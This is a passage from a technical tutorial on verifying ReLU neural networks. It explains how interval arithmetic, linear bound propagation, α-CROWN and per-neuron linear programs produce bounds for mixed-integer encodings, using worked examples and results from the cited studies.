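| 3 of 100 | 97.86 → 98.0 | 18 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 of 100 | 97.93 → 98.09 | 17 | 30 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 5 of 100 | 98.06 → 98.1 | 18 | 32 | 3,000 | 1 |

The share removed barely changed with depth, while the time grew almost a thousandfold. The share of connections removed is larger than the share of neurons because a connection disappears when the neuron at either end does. Wider layers also took longer. With two layers of 800 neurons and a weaker penalty, ISA took about 1,300 seconds and removed 12% of the neurons.

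Autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer, compressed the most. With strong regularization, ISA finished in about three seconds on networks with hidden layers of 100, 10 and 100 neurons, and 95% of the neurons could be removed. In most of these networks every hidden layer was stable, a result not expected in the 2020 paper for a large domain. But training had produced networks that were close to linear and less accurate, with reconstruction error up by about 70%.

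Training images alone cannot prove that a neuron is stable. On average, 32% of the neurons in the MNIST classifiers never changed state on the training images, but about 1% of those did on the test images, and others could on the many remaining inputs in the domain. Treating neurons that can change state as stable in a verification program would have the same effect as an invalid bound.

### Stability everywhere and stability near one input

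Serra and colleagues needed neurons that are stable on the whole input space, because the compressed network has to work for any image. Tjeng and colleagues needed stability only around the image they were verifying, which is a much weaker requirement. In their small certified network, about 97% of the ReLUs were provably stable when each pixel could change by at most 0.1, while Serra and colleagues found no stable neurons in their unregularized two-layer MNIST networks of 2020. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Tjeng and colleagues also varied the allowed change within the same network. The number of possibly unstable neurons grew as the allowed change increased, and in the small certified network, which had been trained for changes of up to 0.1, it rose sharply just above 0.102.

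Verifying this network with bounds valid for every possible image, instead of only those near the test image, raised the average number of search nodes from 1.9 to 650. Both looser constants and additional unstable neurons contributed to the increase.

Simplifications based on local stability are valid only on the domain where the bounds hold. In the example network, merging the first layer reduced D's pre-activation to 2x1 − 1 for x1 in [0.4, 1] and x2 in [−0.4, 0.4]. At (0.2, 1), which is outside that box, the formula gives −0.6, so the output would be 0, but the real network outputs 0.2. A verifier therefore has to build a new simplified program for each image.

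Some domains fall between these two extremes. Serra and colleagues limited the sum of the 784 pixel values to between 15 and 320, the range they had observed in MNIST, instead of allowing anything from 0 to 784. ISA ran faster in about 70% of cases, and its geometric mean runtime fell by 18%.

Bounds that hold on a large domain also hold on every part of it, so someone verifying many images can test every neuron once over the whole input space and then, around each image, test only those not already proved stable. For networks like the unregularized ones of 2020, the first test would find no stable neurons.

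## How can bounds be computed without calling a solver?

Interval arithmetic and linear bound propagation both produce valid bounds using only additions, multiplications and comparisons. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as running the network twice, but it ignores how neurons depend on one another. Linear bound propagation captures part of that dependence but requires more computation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes such methods as sound but incomplete, meaning that they never confirm a false property but may fail to confirm a true one.

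### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose each output hᵢ of the previous layer lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. (For the first layer, these are the limits of the inputs.) The next pre-activation, a = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, is largest when every term of the sum is largest. That means taking Uᵢ where the weight is positive and Lᵢ where it is negative, and the reverse for the smallest value:

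- u = b + Σ max(wᵢLᵢ, wᵢUᵢ)
- l = b + Σ min(wᵢLᵢ, wᵢUᵢ)

The neuron's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), which serve as L and U for the next layer. Grimstad and Andersson include this clipping in their formula. Without it, the next layer's bounds can be invalid, because a neuron with a negative u outputs 0, which is above u.

In the example network, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. Suppose another neuron had the pre-activation 3h1 − 2h2 + 1. Its upper bound would be 3·2 − 2·0 + 1 = 7 and its lower bound 3·0 − 2·2 + 1 = −3.

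Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use an equivalent form that is faster for whole layers. It describes each interval by its center c = (L + U)/2 and its radius r = (U − L)/2. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new center and radius are

- center: Wc + b
- radius: |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bounds are the center minus the radius and the center plus the radius. For the neuron above, c and r are both 1 for each input, so the center is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, the radius is 3 + 2 = 5, and the bounds are again −3 and 7.

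This form takes two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. The ReLU step still needs the endpoints, so the software switches between the two forms, but this adds little computation. Gowal and colleagues put the total computation at about two forward passes through the network.

### Exact in the first layer, loose afterwards

If the input domain is a box, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer. Each input can take either end of its range regardless of the others, so some corner of the box attains the bound. For instance, neuron 1 reaches its upper bound of 2 at (1, 1). *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to avoid building integer programs for the first layer.

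This works only if the domain is a box. If the inputs also had to satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 1, neuron 1 could not exceed 1, but interval arithmetic would still give an upper bound of 2. Serra and colleagues imposed this kind of constraint when they limited the sum of all pixel values.

From the second layer on, the values entering a neuron all depend on the same network inputs, so they cannot vary independently. In the example, h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 0, and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h1 is 0. Their sum never exceeds 2, but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gets an upper bound of 4.

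| Neuron | Interval bounds | Exact bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | [−5, −1] | [−5, −3] |
| B | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−3.5, −1.5] |
| C | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, −0.5] |
| D | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] |

Interval arithmetic proves only neuron A inactive, although B and C are inactive too. Its bounds can still be exact in the second layer. For 3h1 − 2h2 + 1, the bounds of −3 and 7 are exact because the inputs that maximize h1 also minimize h2, and those that minimize h1 also maximize h2.

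Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculated exactly how much tightness interval arithmetic loses in networks without ReLUs. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and an input box of radius r, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|r, while interval arithmetic gives |W₂||W₁|r. The interval radius can be larger because it takes absolute values before adding up an input's effects along different paths through the network, so those effects cannot cancel as they can in the exact formula.

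Without its ReLUs, the example network would compute h1 + h2 = 2x1, which has a radius of 2. Interval arithmetic gives a radius of 4, because x2 enters once with weight 1 and once with weight −1, and interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of these weights instead of letting them cancel. Mao and colleagues proved that the two formulas agree on every box only if, for each input and each output, the products of weights along all the paths between them have the same sign or are zero. Few trained networks are likely to meet this condition.

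A verifier that compares two label scores can easily avoid part of this loss by bounding their difference directly instead of bounding each score. Suppose the scores are y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1, with h1 and h2 between 0 and 2. With separate bounds, y2 could exceed y1 by 2, because y2 can be as high as 2 and y1 as low as 0. But the difference y2 − y1 equals −h2, which is never positive. Gowal and colleagues bound the difference by merging the comparison into the weights of the last layer, the same way a modeler merges a stable layer into the next.

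### How the looseness grows with depth

Interval widths usually grow from layer to layer, and we can calculate how fast they grow for random weights. Suppose every layer has n neurons, zero biases, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common way to initialize a ReLU network.

1. The average absolute value of such a weight is 2/√(πn). A pre-activation's radius adds up n absolute weights, each multiplied by the radius of one previous output. On average it is therefore n · 2/√(πn), or about 1.13√n, times the average radius of those outputs.
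2. The ReLU halves the radius on average. For a given radius r, a center at c is as likely as one at −c. After clipping at zero, the widths of these two intervals add up to 2r, so their average width is r, half of what it was.
3. From one layer's pre-activations to the next, the average radius therefore grows by a factor of about 0.56√n.

At a width of 256, the factor is about 9, so five steps multiply the radius by about 60,000. But with a variance of 2/n, the typical size of the pre-activations at any one input stays about the same from layer to layer, which is why people choose that variance.

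The factor depends on the scale of the weights, and halving every weight would halve it. The bounds would not become relatively tighter, because the true ranges would shrink just as much. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness, the exact width divided by the interval width. For two random layers of width n without a ReLU, expected tightness is about 1.25/√n whatever the variance, or 0.056 at a width of 500, and it falls exponentially with depth. With a ReLU between the layers, expected tightness is about √2 times higher in wide networks. At a width of 256 it is about 0.11, so the interval bounds are about nine times too wide, the same factor as in the calculation above.

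*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports the same pattern in an untrained convolutional network, where interval bounds "explode at initialization", especially in wide layers.

These factors may not hold for a trained network, because training changes the weights, but the intervals can still be very loose. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Its tightness for very small input boxes was 0.001, so the interval bounds were about a thousand times too wide.

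Plate and colleagues (2025) found that the big-M constants from interval arithmetic grew exponentially with depth in a trained network with ten hidden layers. With random weights, the constants would grow by a factor of about 2.8 per layer for their layers of 25 neurons, or about 4 for those of 50. Their result supports exponential growth, but not these particular factors. Solving linear programs reduced the constants in the last layer by a factor of roughly 100, though the constants still grew exponentially with depth.

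### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation delays putting in numbers. Where interval arithmetic records only that h1 is at most 2, linear bound propagation records that h1 is at most (a1 + 2)/2, and it keeps such formulas until it has written everything in terms of the network's inputs. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, which appeared in 2018 and 2019, are well-known versions. To bound a neuron's pre-activation, they proceed as follows:

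1. Take the bounds l and u already computed for every neuron in the earlier layers.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), the top side of the triangle in the LP relaxation. The lower line is h ≥ αa, with a slope α between 0 and 1. A stable neuron needs no such lines, since its output is exactly a or exactly 0.
3. Write the pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. For an upper bound, replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
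4. Replace each a in the result with its own weighted sum, collect the terms, and repeat step 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximize or minimize the resulting linear function over the box by moving each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

For h1 + h2 in the example, both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound uses the two upper lines:

h1 + h2 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 + (a2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2.

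Since x1 is at most 1, the bound is 3, compared with 4 from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 2. The bound is tighter than interval arithmetic's because x2 cancels before any numbers are substituted. The upper bounds on B, C and D fall to −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the negative bound on B proves that it is inactive. A linear program gives the same values in this example.

The same procedure works through more layers. To bound the output of neuron D, we replace it with its upper line and then substitute the formula for h1 + h2. With interval bounds [−1, 3] on D, the upper line is 0.75(h1 + h2), which is at most 0.75(x1 + 2), and therefore at most 2.25. With the tighter bounds [−1, 2], the same steps give 2. Because tighter bounds on the middle layers improve every later bound, software often runs the whole procedure for each layer in turn instead of only for the output.

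Substituting back to the input for every neuron takes more computation than interval arithmetic. For L layers of n neurons each, interval arithmetic takes about 2Ln² multiplications. With substitution, the count grows roughly as L²n³, because each layer requires a series of products between full matrices. For six layers of 256 neurons, this is several hundred times as many multiplications. Graphics processors handle such products well, so the difference in running time can be much smaller.

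### Choosing the lower line

The upper line is the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU between l and u. There is no equally clear choice for the lower line. The ReLU is above both h = 0 and h = a, but this method can carry only one lower line per neuron through the substitution. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, but the resulting bounds can differ greatly.

In the example, lower-bounding h1 + h2 with a slope of 1 for both neurons gives h1 + h2 ≥ a1 + a2 = 2x1, which can be as low as −2. This is worse than interval arithmetic, which gives 0 because neither output can be negative. A slope of 0 for both neurons also gives 0, which is exact.

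A slope of 1 is sometimes better than a slope of 0. If x1 lies in [0.2, 1] and x2 in [−0.4, 0.4], both first-layer neurons range from −0.2 to 1.4. A slope of 1 again gives h1 + h2 ≥ 2x1, which is now at least 0.4, the exact minimum, while a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of 0.

The best slope for the lower line is sometimes between 0 and 1. For example, max(0, x) − 0.5x has a minimum of 0 over x in [−1, 1]. This function can occur in a network if a second neuron is always active and passes x on. Replacing max(0, x) with the lower line αx gives (α − 0.5)x, so a slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum, while slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −0.5.

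The original methods choose slopes by fixed rules. Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which gives a slope of 0.5 and a lower bound of −1 in the first example. DeepPoly and the usual form of CROWN choose a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines, so the slope is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller. Zhao and colleagues point out that CROWN and DeepPoly use the same relaxation and so give the same bounds.

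The area rule sets each neuron's slope separately, without regard to the quantity being bounded. If x1 ranges from −0.9 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, both first-layer neurons range from −1.9 to 2. The rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a lower bound of −1.8 on h1 + h2, although slopes of 0 would give a lower bound of 0.

α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. In the first example, the lower bound is −2 max(α1, α2), so the optimizer lowers the larger slope until both are 0. The bound is valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. The best slopes for one neuron's lower bound may be poor for another's, so the software can optimize them separately for each bound.

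Choosing better slopes for the lower lines can tighten a bound only if its calculation uses those lines. The upper bound of 3 on h1 + h2 uses only upper lines, so neuron C remains unstable whatever slopes we choose. Zhao and colleagues note that, in general, α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds than linear programs solved for each neuron. A method has to take the binary variables into account to get tighter bounds than those linear programs give.

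### Combining bounds from several methods

Since every method gives valid bounds, the user can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found for each neuron. For neuron D, this gives a tighter interval than either method alone. The last column gives the relaxation error at a = 0.

| Method | Bounds on D | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 3] | 0.75 |
| Linear bound propagation, slope 1 | [−3, 2] | 1.2 |
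| Both combined | [−1, 2] | 0.67 |

Linear propagation with a poorly chosen slope would have made D's encoding looser than interval arithmetic did, even though it gave the better upper bound. Keeping the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound from the two methods takes only two comparisons per neuron, and interval arithmetic is so fast that there is little reason to leave it out. It is best to combine the bounds before moving on to the next layer, because that layer's calculation depends on them.

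### Passing the bounds to an integer program

The modeler uses the computed bounds as the constants in the integer program. Zhao and colleagues also add them as explicit limits on each neuron's pre-activation and output.

They compared the methods on a public set of verification problems for handwritten digits, using networks with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The open-source package auto_LiRPA computed the bounds on a graphics processor, and Gurobi then solved the integer programs, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. The table covers the 85 problems on which all the methods ran. All columns except "problems settled" show averages. The property holds if the network's minimum is at least 0.

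| Method | Width, u − l | Stable neurons | Minimum in the LP relaxation | Problems settled | Bound time (s) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,028 | 122 | −25,232 | 37 | 3.5 | 709 |
| CROWN | 96 | 454 | −1,169 | 62 | 3.5 | 346 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 487 | −578 | 61 | 4.9 | 341 |

Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN narrowed the bounds by a factor of 21 and raised the share of stable neurons from 16% to 60%. Gurobi settled 25 more problems, and computing the bounds did not take measurably longer. CROWN does far more arithmetic than interval arithmetic, so the identical times are probably mostly fixed overhead.

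Optimizing the slopes nearly halved the width again but made little difference to the integer programs. Gurobi settled one problem fewer and was only slightly faster on average. Unfinished runs make up most of these averages. With CROWN bounds, the 23 problems that reached the time limit would alone account for about 325 of the 349 seconds. Even with α-CROWN, the relaxation's minimum was far below zero, so Gurobi still had a lot of work left. Bounds from integer programs solved for each neuron were considerably tighter.

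Many current verifiers rely less on MILP solvers and do the branch and bound themselves. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, describes how the verifier computes a linear lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive and minimizes that bound over the input box. If the minimum is not positive, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, handling tens of thousands of parts at once on a GPU.

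The same verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU, as a MILP solver does. It uses β-CROWN to avoid solving a linear program for each part. In the part where a neuron is active, the verifier subtracts βa from the function it is minimizing, where a is the neuron's pre-activation and β ≥ 0. Because a is not negative there, this can only lower the function, so the bound is valid. The verifier then adjusts β together with the slopes to make the bound as high as possible.

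MILP solvers can still support these systems. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, explain that most verifiers use fast methods such as bound propagation because solving linear programs for every neuron takes too much computation. An extension called GCP-CROWN passes the problem to a MILP solver as an integer program, mainly to produce cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation without removing any integer solution. The verifier adds these constraints to its own bound propagation.

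The solver's cutting planes worked well on smaller networks. On one benchmark, where at most 27 problems could be verified, Zhou and colleagues verified 25 with the cutting planes and 20 without them. The cutting planes didn't help on two sets of larger image classifiers. On one set, they verified 119 problems both with and without the cutting planes, and on the other, 134 with them and 135 without. For large networks, the solver may not return any cutting planes before the time limit.

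General MILP solvers are still often used to optimize over trained networks. For these problems, Plate and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to obtain the big-M constants: interval arithmetic and solver-based tightening. Solver-based tightening needs starting bounds, because its programs contain big-M constants for the earlier layers. Grimstad and Andersson start all their solver-based procedures from interval bounds. Linear bound propagation can provide tighter starting bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) illustrates this for linear programs. Of the three LP-based verifiers it uses for comparison, one takes its bounds on the middle layers from CROWN and another uses jointly optimized bounds.

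## How does solving linear programs for each neuron tighten the bounds?

A linear program can use the relaxation triangles of all earlier neurons at once to bound a pre-activation. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of the previous layer, and linear bound propagation keeps only a single linear lower bound per ReLU. Solving two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound, gives the tightest bounds that the triangles allow, but takes much more computation than either of these methods. This is the LP-based form of optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT).

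### The two programs

Take a neuron in layer k with weights wᵢ and bias b, and let hᵢ be the outputs of layer k − 1. Its upper bound is the optimal value of this program:

maximize b + Σ wᵢhᵢ

subject to

- the inputs lie in the input domain
- for every neuron in layers 1 to k − 1, a equals its own weighted sum plus bias
- for every unstable neuron in those layers, h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)
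- for every stable neuron in those layers, h = a if it is active and h = 0 if it is inactive.

Minimizing the same expression gives the lower bound. The l and u in the constraints are the bounds of the earlier neurons, so they are constants here. The program leaves out the neuron's own ReLU and all later layers.

The linear program's maximum is always a valid upper bound on the neuron's pre-activation, because every input in the domain, together with the values the network computes from it, satisfies all the constraints.

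The linear program can also handle domains that are not boxes. With the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which interval arithmetic did not use, it gives neuron 1 its exact upper bound of 1.

### The algorithm

The procedure works through the network from the first layer to the last:

```
start with bounds l, u from interval arithmetic
for each layer k = 1, 2, ..., K:
    P = constraints for the input domain and layers 1 to k-1,
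        written with the current l and u
    for each neuron j in layer k:          (in parallel)
        u_new = maximum of a[k,j] over P
        l_new = minimum of a[k,j] over P
    for each neuron j in layer k:
        u[k,j] = smaller of u[k,j] and u_new
        l[k,j] = larger of l[k,j] and l_new
return l, u
```

We tighten the layers in order because the linear programs for layer k contain the bounds of all earlier layers. If we started with the last layer, its programs would contain the loose interval bounds, and we would have to solve them again after tightening the earlier layers.

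A computer can solve the linear programs for a layer in any order, or all at the same time, because each neuron's program does not contain the bounds of the other neurons in that layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, distributed the programs over a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The linear programs for a layer have the same constraints and differ only in the objective, so the software can build the constraints once per layer. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the set of feasible solutions. Changing the objective doesn't change that set, so the solver can start from the previous optimum instead of searching for a first feasible solution again.

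A network with N neurons needs 2N programs. If the domain is a box, it needs fewer, because interval arithmetic is then exact in the first layer. With six hidden layers of 256 neurons, layers two to six need 2,560 programs. The programs grow with depth, from 256 earlier neurons in those for the second layer to 1,280 in those for the sixth. Salman and colleagues found that the average solve time rose from layer to layer. They estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 100,000 programs for ten images, counting one per neuron for each image. At ten seconds each, that is 11 days of computation on one processor.

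### The example network

Neurons A, B, C and D share the weighted sum h1 + h2, so two linear programs, one maximizing the sum and one minimizing it, are enough for all four. As in linear bound propagation, the upper lines of neurons 1 and 2 limit the sum to x1 + 2, and therefore to 3. The first program reaches this value at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both pre-activations are 1 and the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, while the real network computes h1 = h2 = 1. The minimum is 0, which is exact.

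| Neuron | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [−5, −1] | [−5, −2] | [−5, −3] |
| B | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−3.5, −0.5] | [−3.5, −1.5] |
| C | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | [−2.5, −0.5] |
| D | [−1, 3] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 1] |

The linear programs prove that B is inactive, but C still appears unstable.

Grimstad and Andersson measured the improvement on ten untrained networks with three inputs and hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons. Linear programs reduced the average distance between the bounds from 3.66 to 1.94.

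### Why an implied bound still helps

Adding the new bound on D as the constraint a ≤ 2 would not by itself remove any solutions from the relaxation. We found the bound by maximizing a over the relaxation, so every solution already satisfies it.

But the slope of D's upper line also depends on u. With the interval bounds [−1, 3], the line is h ≤ 0.75(a + 1), which allows an output of 2.25 at a = 2. With u = 2, it becomes h ≤ 0.67(a + 1), which allows only 2 at the same point. The old line had to pass through (3, 3) because the ReLU outputs 3 when its input is 3. Once we know that a never exceeds 2, the line only has to reach (2, 2), so it is lower everywhere to the right of a = −1.

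The tighter line removes solutions that the relaxation used to allow, such as a = 2 with h = 2.25. Any later neuron that receives D's output can then get tighter bounds, which lower its upper line.

A second pass through the network would not change the bounds if the only constraints come from the input domain. Each program in the first pass already contained the final bounds of all earlier layers, so the second pass would solve the same programs.

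### Output constraints and repeated passes

When the problem also restricts the output, as a verification query does when it searches for a counterexample, that restriction can narrow the range of an earlier neuron. The linear programs must include the later layers to use it, so Grimstad and Andersson keep all layers in their LP-based procedure. They note that running the procedure several times can tighten the bounds further, because the bounds of deeper neurons from one run affect earlier neurons in the next.

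Suppose we search the example network for inputs where D's output is at least 0.5. D's pre-activation must then also be at least 0.5, so h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. In the following passes, we solve the linear programs for neurons 1 and 2 before updating either one's bounds.

1. The two upper lines add up to x1 + 2, which must be at least 1.5, so x1 ≥ −0.5. Since x2 ≥ −1, the pre-activation a1 = x1 + x2 is at least −1.5. By symmetry, so is a2.
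2. With l = −1.5, both upper lines are lower than before, and their sum is (4/7)(2x1 + 3). This must be at least 1.5, so x1 ≥ −0.19 and the lower bound rises to −1.19.
3. The same calculation raises it to −0.99, and further passes bring it closer and closer to −0.67.

The exact lower bound is −0.5, so repeated passes recover most but not all of the possible improvement. The first pass tightens the bound by cutting off inputs, and later passes tighten it by moving the upper lines.

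These bounds hold only for inputs that satisfy the output constraint. They are valid in an integer program that contains the same constraint, but a user cannot reuse them for a different query.

Limiting the network's output may tighten the bounds only slightly in practice. When Grimstad and Andersson narrowed the permitted output of their ten random networks from [−1, 1] to exactly 0, the average distance between the LP-based bounds in a single pass fell only from 1.94 to 1.91. They argue that information travels backward through a network much more weakly than forward, so they process the layers from first to last even when the output has limits.

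### Comparison with linear bound propagation

Both methods give h1 + h2 ≤ 3 because this bound uses only the upper lines, which they share. Their bounds can differ when a calculation needs lower lines. The linear program contains both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. Adding (1 − α) times the first and α times the second gives h ≥ αa, which is the lower line with slope α. The linear program can combine the two inequalities in the proportion that gives the best bound, while CROWN fixes the slope in advance. In the earlier example where CROWN's rule gave a lower bound of −1.8 on h1 + h2, the linear program gives 0.

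In deeper networks, substitution usually produces both positive and negative coefficients, so upper bounds depend on the lower lines as well as the upper ones. A poor slope for a lower line then loosens the bounds of one layer, which loosens the triangle relaxations of the next.

*Fastened CROWN* (2019) gives conditions under which the linear program and CROWN produce exactly the same bounds. Both methods must use the same single upper line and single lower line for each neuron, and they must keep those lines fixed whichever later neuron they are bounding. If the second condition fails, the bounds can differ even when both methods use the same lines.

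Substitution is one way of solving such a program. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) describes it as Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a classical procedure for removing variables from a system of inequalities by adding multiples of the inequalities together. When each neuron has one upper and one lower linear bound, each step leaves only one inequality to carry forward.

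α-CROWN, which optimizes the slopes, can close this gap. For a single bound, the best possible slopes give the same value as the linear program, as long as the earlier l and u are no tighter than the relaxation itself implies. Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe α-CROWN as able to match the limit of this relaxation. Matching it throughout the network would require the best slopes for each bound of each neuron, whereas real software takes a limited number of gradient steps.

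This equality can fail when some bounds come from a stronger method. Suppose we know D's exact bounds, [−1, 1]. Substitution uses the upper line (a + 1)/2 = (h1 + h2)/2 and gives an upper bound of 1.5 on D's output. The linear program also contains h ≥ a, which together with the upper line forces a ≤ 1, so it gives 1. Capping D's output at its known upper bound would also give 1 here, but it would not fully replace h ≥ a when a later neuron adds several outputs. A user who mixes bounds from different methods can therefore still get tighter bounds by solving a linear program, even after optimizing the slopes.

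Bound propagation can also give tighter bounds than a linear program if it tightens the intermediate bounds as well. *Beta-CROWN* points out that verifiers often build the linear program around intermediate bounds that a faster method computed in advance. To keep the number of variables manageable, *Beta-CROWN* shares slopes among the neurons of each layer.

The quality of an integer program also depends on which bounds the software optimizes. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that its α-CROWN optimization measures progress only by the output bounds, which can make intermediate bounds less precise. If the software does not optimize the slopes for the intermediate bounds, those bounds stay at CROWN's values. The integer program uses the intermediate bounds as its big-M constants, so a good output bound does not guarantee a good integer program.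 The linear programs in this section optimize each of those constants directly.

### The limit of the triangle relaxation

C's upper bound of 0.5 comes from the triangles, since the bounds on neurons 1 and 2 are exact. For a single ReLU with known l and u, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains all correct pairs of a and h, so no method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex set containing those pairs can prove C inactive.

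Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. They showed that it applies to interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, and to dual methods, which bound a minimum from below by replacing equations with weighted penalties for violating them. They proved that even a dual method that uses the original ReLU equations instead of the triangles has the same best bound as the linear program.

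To see whether the limit matters in practice, they computed it exactly. They solved linear programs for every hidden neuron, then another set to compare the correct label with each wrong one. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time and about 100 million solver jobs. They would probably have needed less computation if they had used stable neurons to shrink the programs.

The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each entry is a percentage of test images. The MILP column gives the range for the true share of images that the network already misclassifies or could misclassify after some permitted change. The other columns give the share that each method could not prove safe. Fast-Lin is the fast method in the comparison, and it uses the same lines.

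| Training | Permitted change per pixel | MILP range | Linear programs | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The MILP solver had an hour per image, and the table gives ranges where it ran out of time. Even so, in the fourth row it proved 27 percentage points more images safe than the linear programs did. The linear programs improved on Fast-Lin in every row but closed only part of the gap between Fast-Lin and the MILP solver. They came closest to the solver's results on the network with certified training, which minimized a loss based on the same relaxation.

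A second experiment shows the effect of the hidden neurons' bounds more directly. For ten images per network, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest pixel change that each of two approaches could prove harmless. One approach computed the hidden neurons' bounds with the fast method and solved linear programs only for the output, while the other solved them for every neuron. The last column gives the smallest harmful change found by an attack. All values are averages for adversarially trained networks.

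| Hidden layers | Fast-Lin | Linear programs for the output only | Linear programs for every neuron | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| 9 of 100 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| 9 of 500 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.129 |

Solving linear programs for the hidden neurons made no difference in the two-layer network, but it raised the proven change by 30% in the nine-layer network with 500 neurons per layer. This fits how bounds re-enter the relaxation, since tighter triangles can help again at each additional layer. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used ten images per network and the search moved in steps of about 5%. If the attack missed smaller harmful changes, the remaining gap between the proven change and the attack's result also overstates how loose the relaxation is.

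These experiments measured what can be proved from the relaxation alone. A MILP solver starts from the same relaxation and then branches, so bounds too loose for such a proof can still shorten the solver's search.

### Getting past the limit

Salman and colleagues list several ways around the limit: considering the neurons of a layer together, splitting on unstable neurons, or relaxing a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU as one function. The integer programs in the next section in effect split on unstable neurons by keeping the binary variables in the bounding problem.

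The third way still treats one neuron at a time. It limits h in terms of the neuron's individual inputs, where the triangle uses only their sum. For neuron 1 of the example, this gives two upper limits:

- h1 ≤ x1 + 1
- h1 ≤ x2 + 1

Both limits hold on the whole input square, and their average is the triangle's upper line, (a1 + 2)/2, so together they are at least as tight as the triangle and tighter wherever x1 and x2 differ. The corresponding limits for neuron 2 are h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ x2 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2. This bound is exact and proves that C is inactive.

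*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation of single neurons and reports that a fast propagation method based on it outperformed the strongest possible method within the limit. The limit therefore applies only to the triangle relaxation, and a method can pass it without using binary variables or considering several neurons jointly. The tighter relaxation can have exponentially many inequalities for a neuron with many inputs, so an algorithm has to select the useful ones.

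### Solving the programs faster

The linear programs for a layer differ only in their objectives, so they suit GPUs, which are good at repeating the same calculation on many sets of numbers. The simplex method is hard to run this way because it takes a different path between corners of the feasible region for each program. First-order methods instead improve an approximate solution by repeatedly multiplying by the constraint matrix. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) notes that people traditionally thought these methods could not reach high accuracy, but that PDLP, a recent first-order solver, has performed well in tests.

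Blin, Gualandi and colleagues extended the approach to solve many programs at once in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026). They store the current solutions as the columns of a matrix, so one matrix multiplication updates all of them. On one test problem, these multiplications took the same time for 512 programs as for 32.

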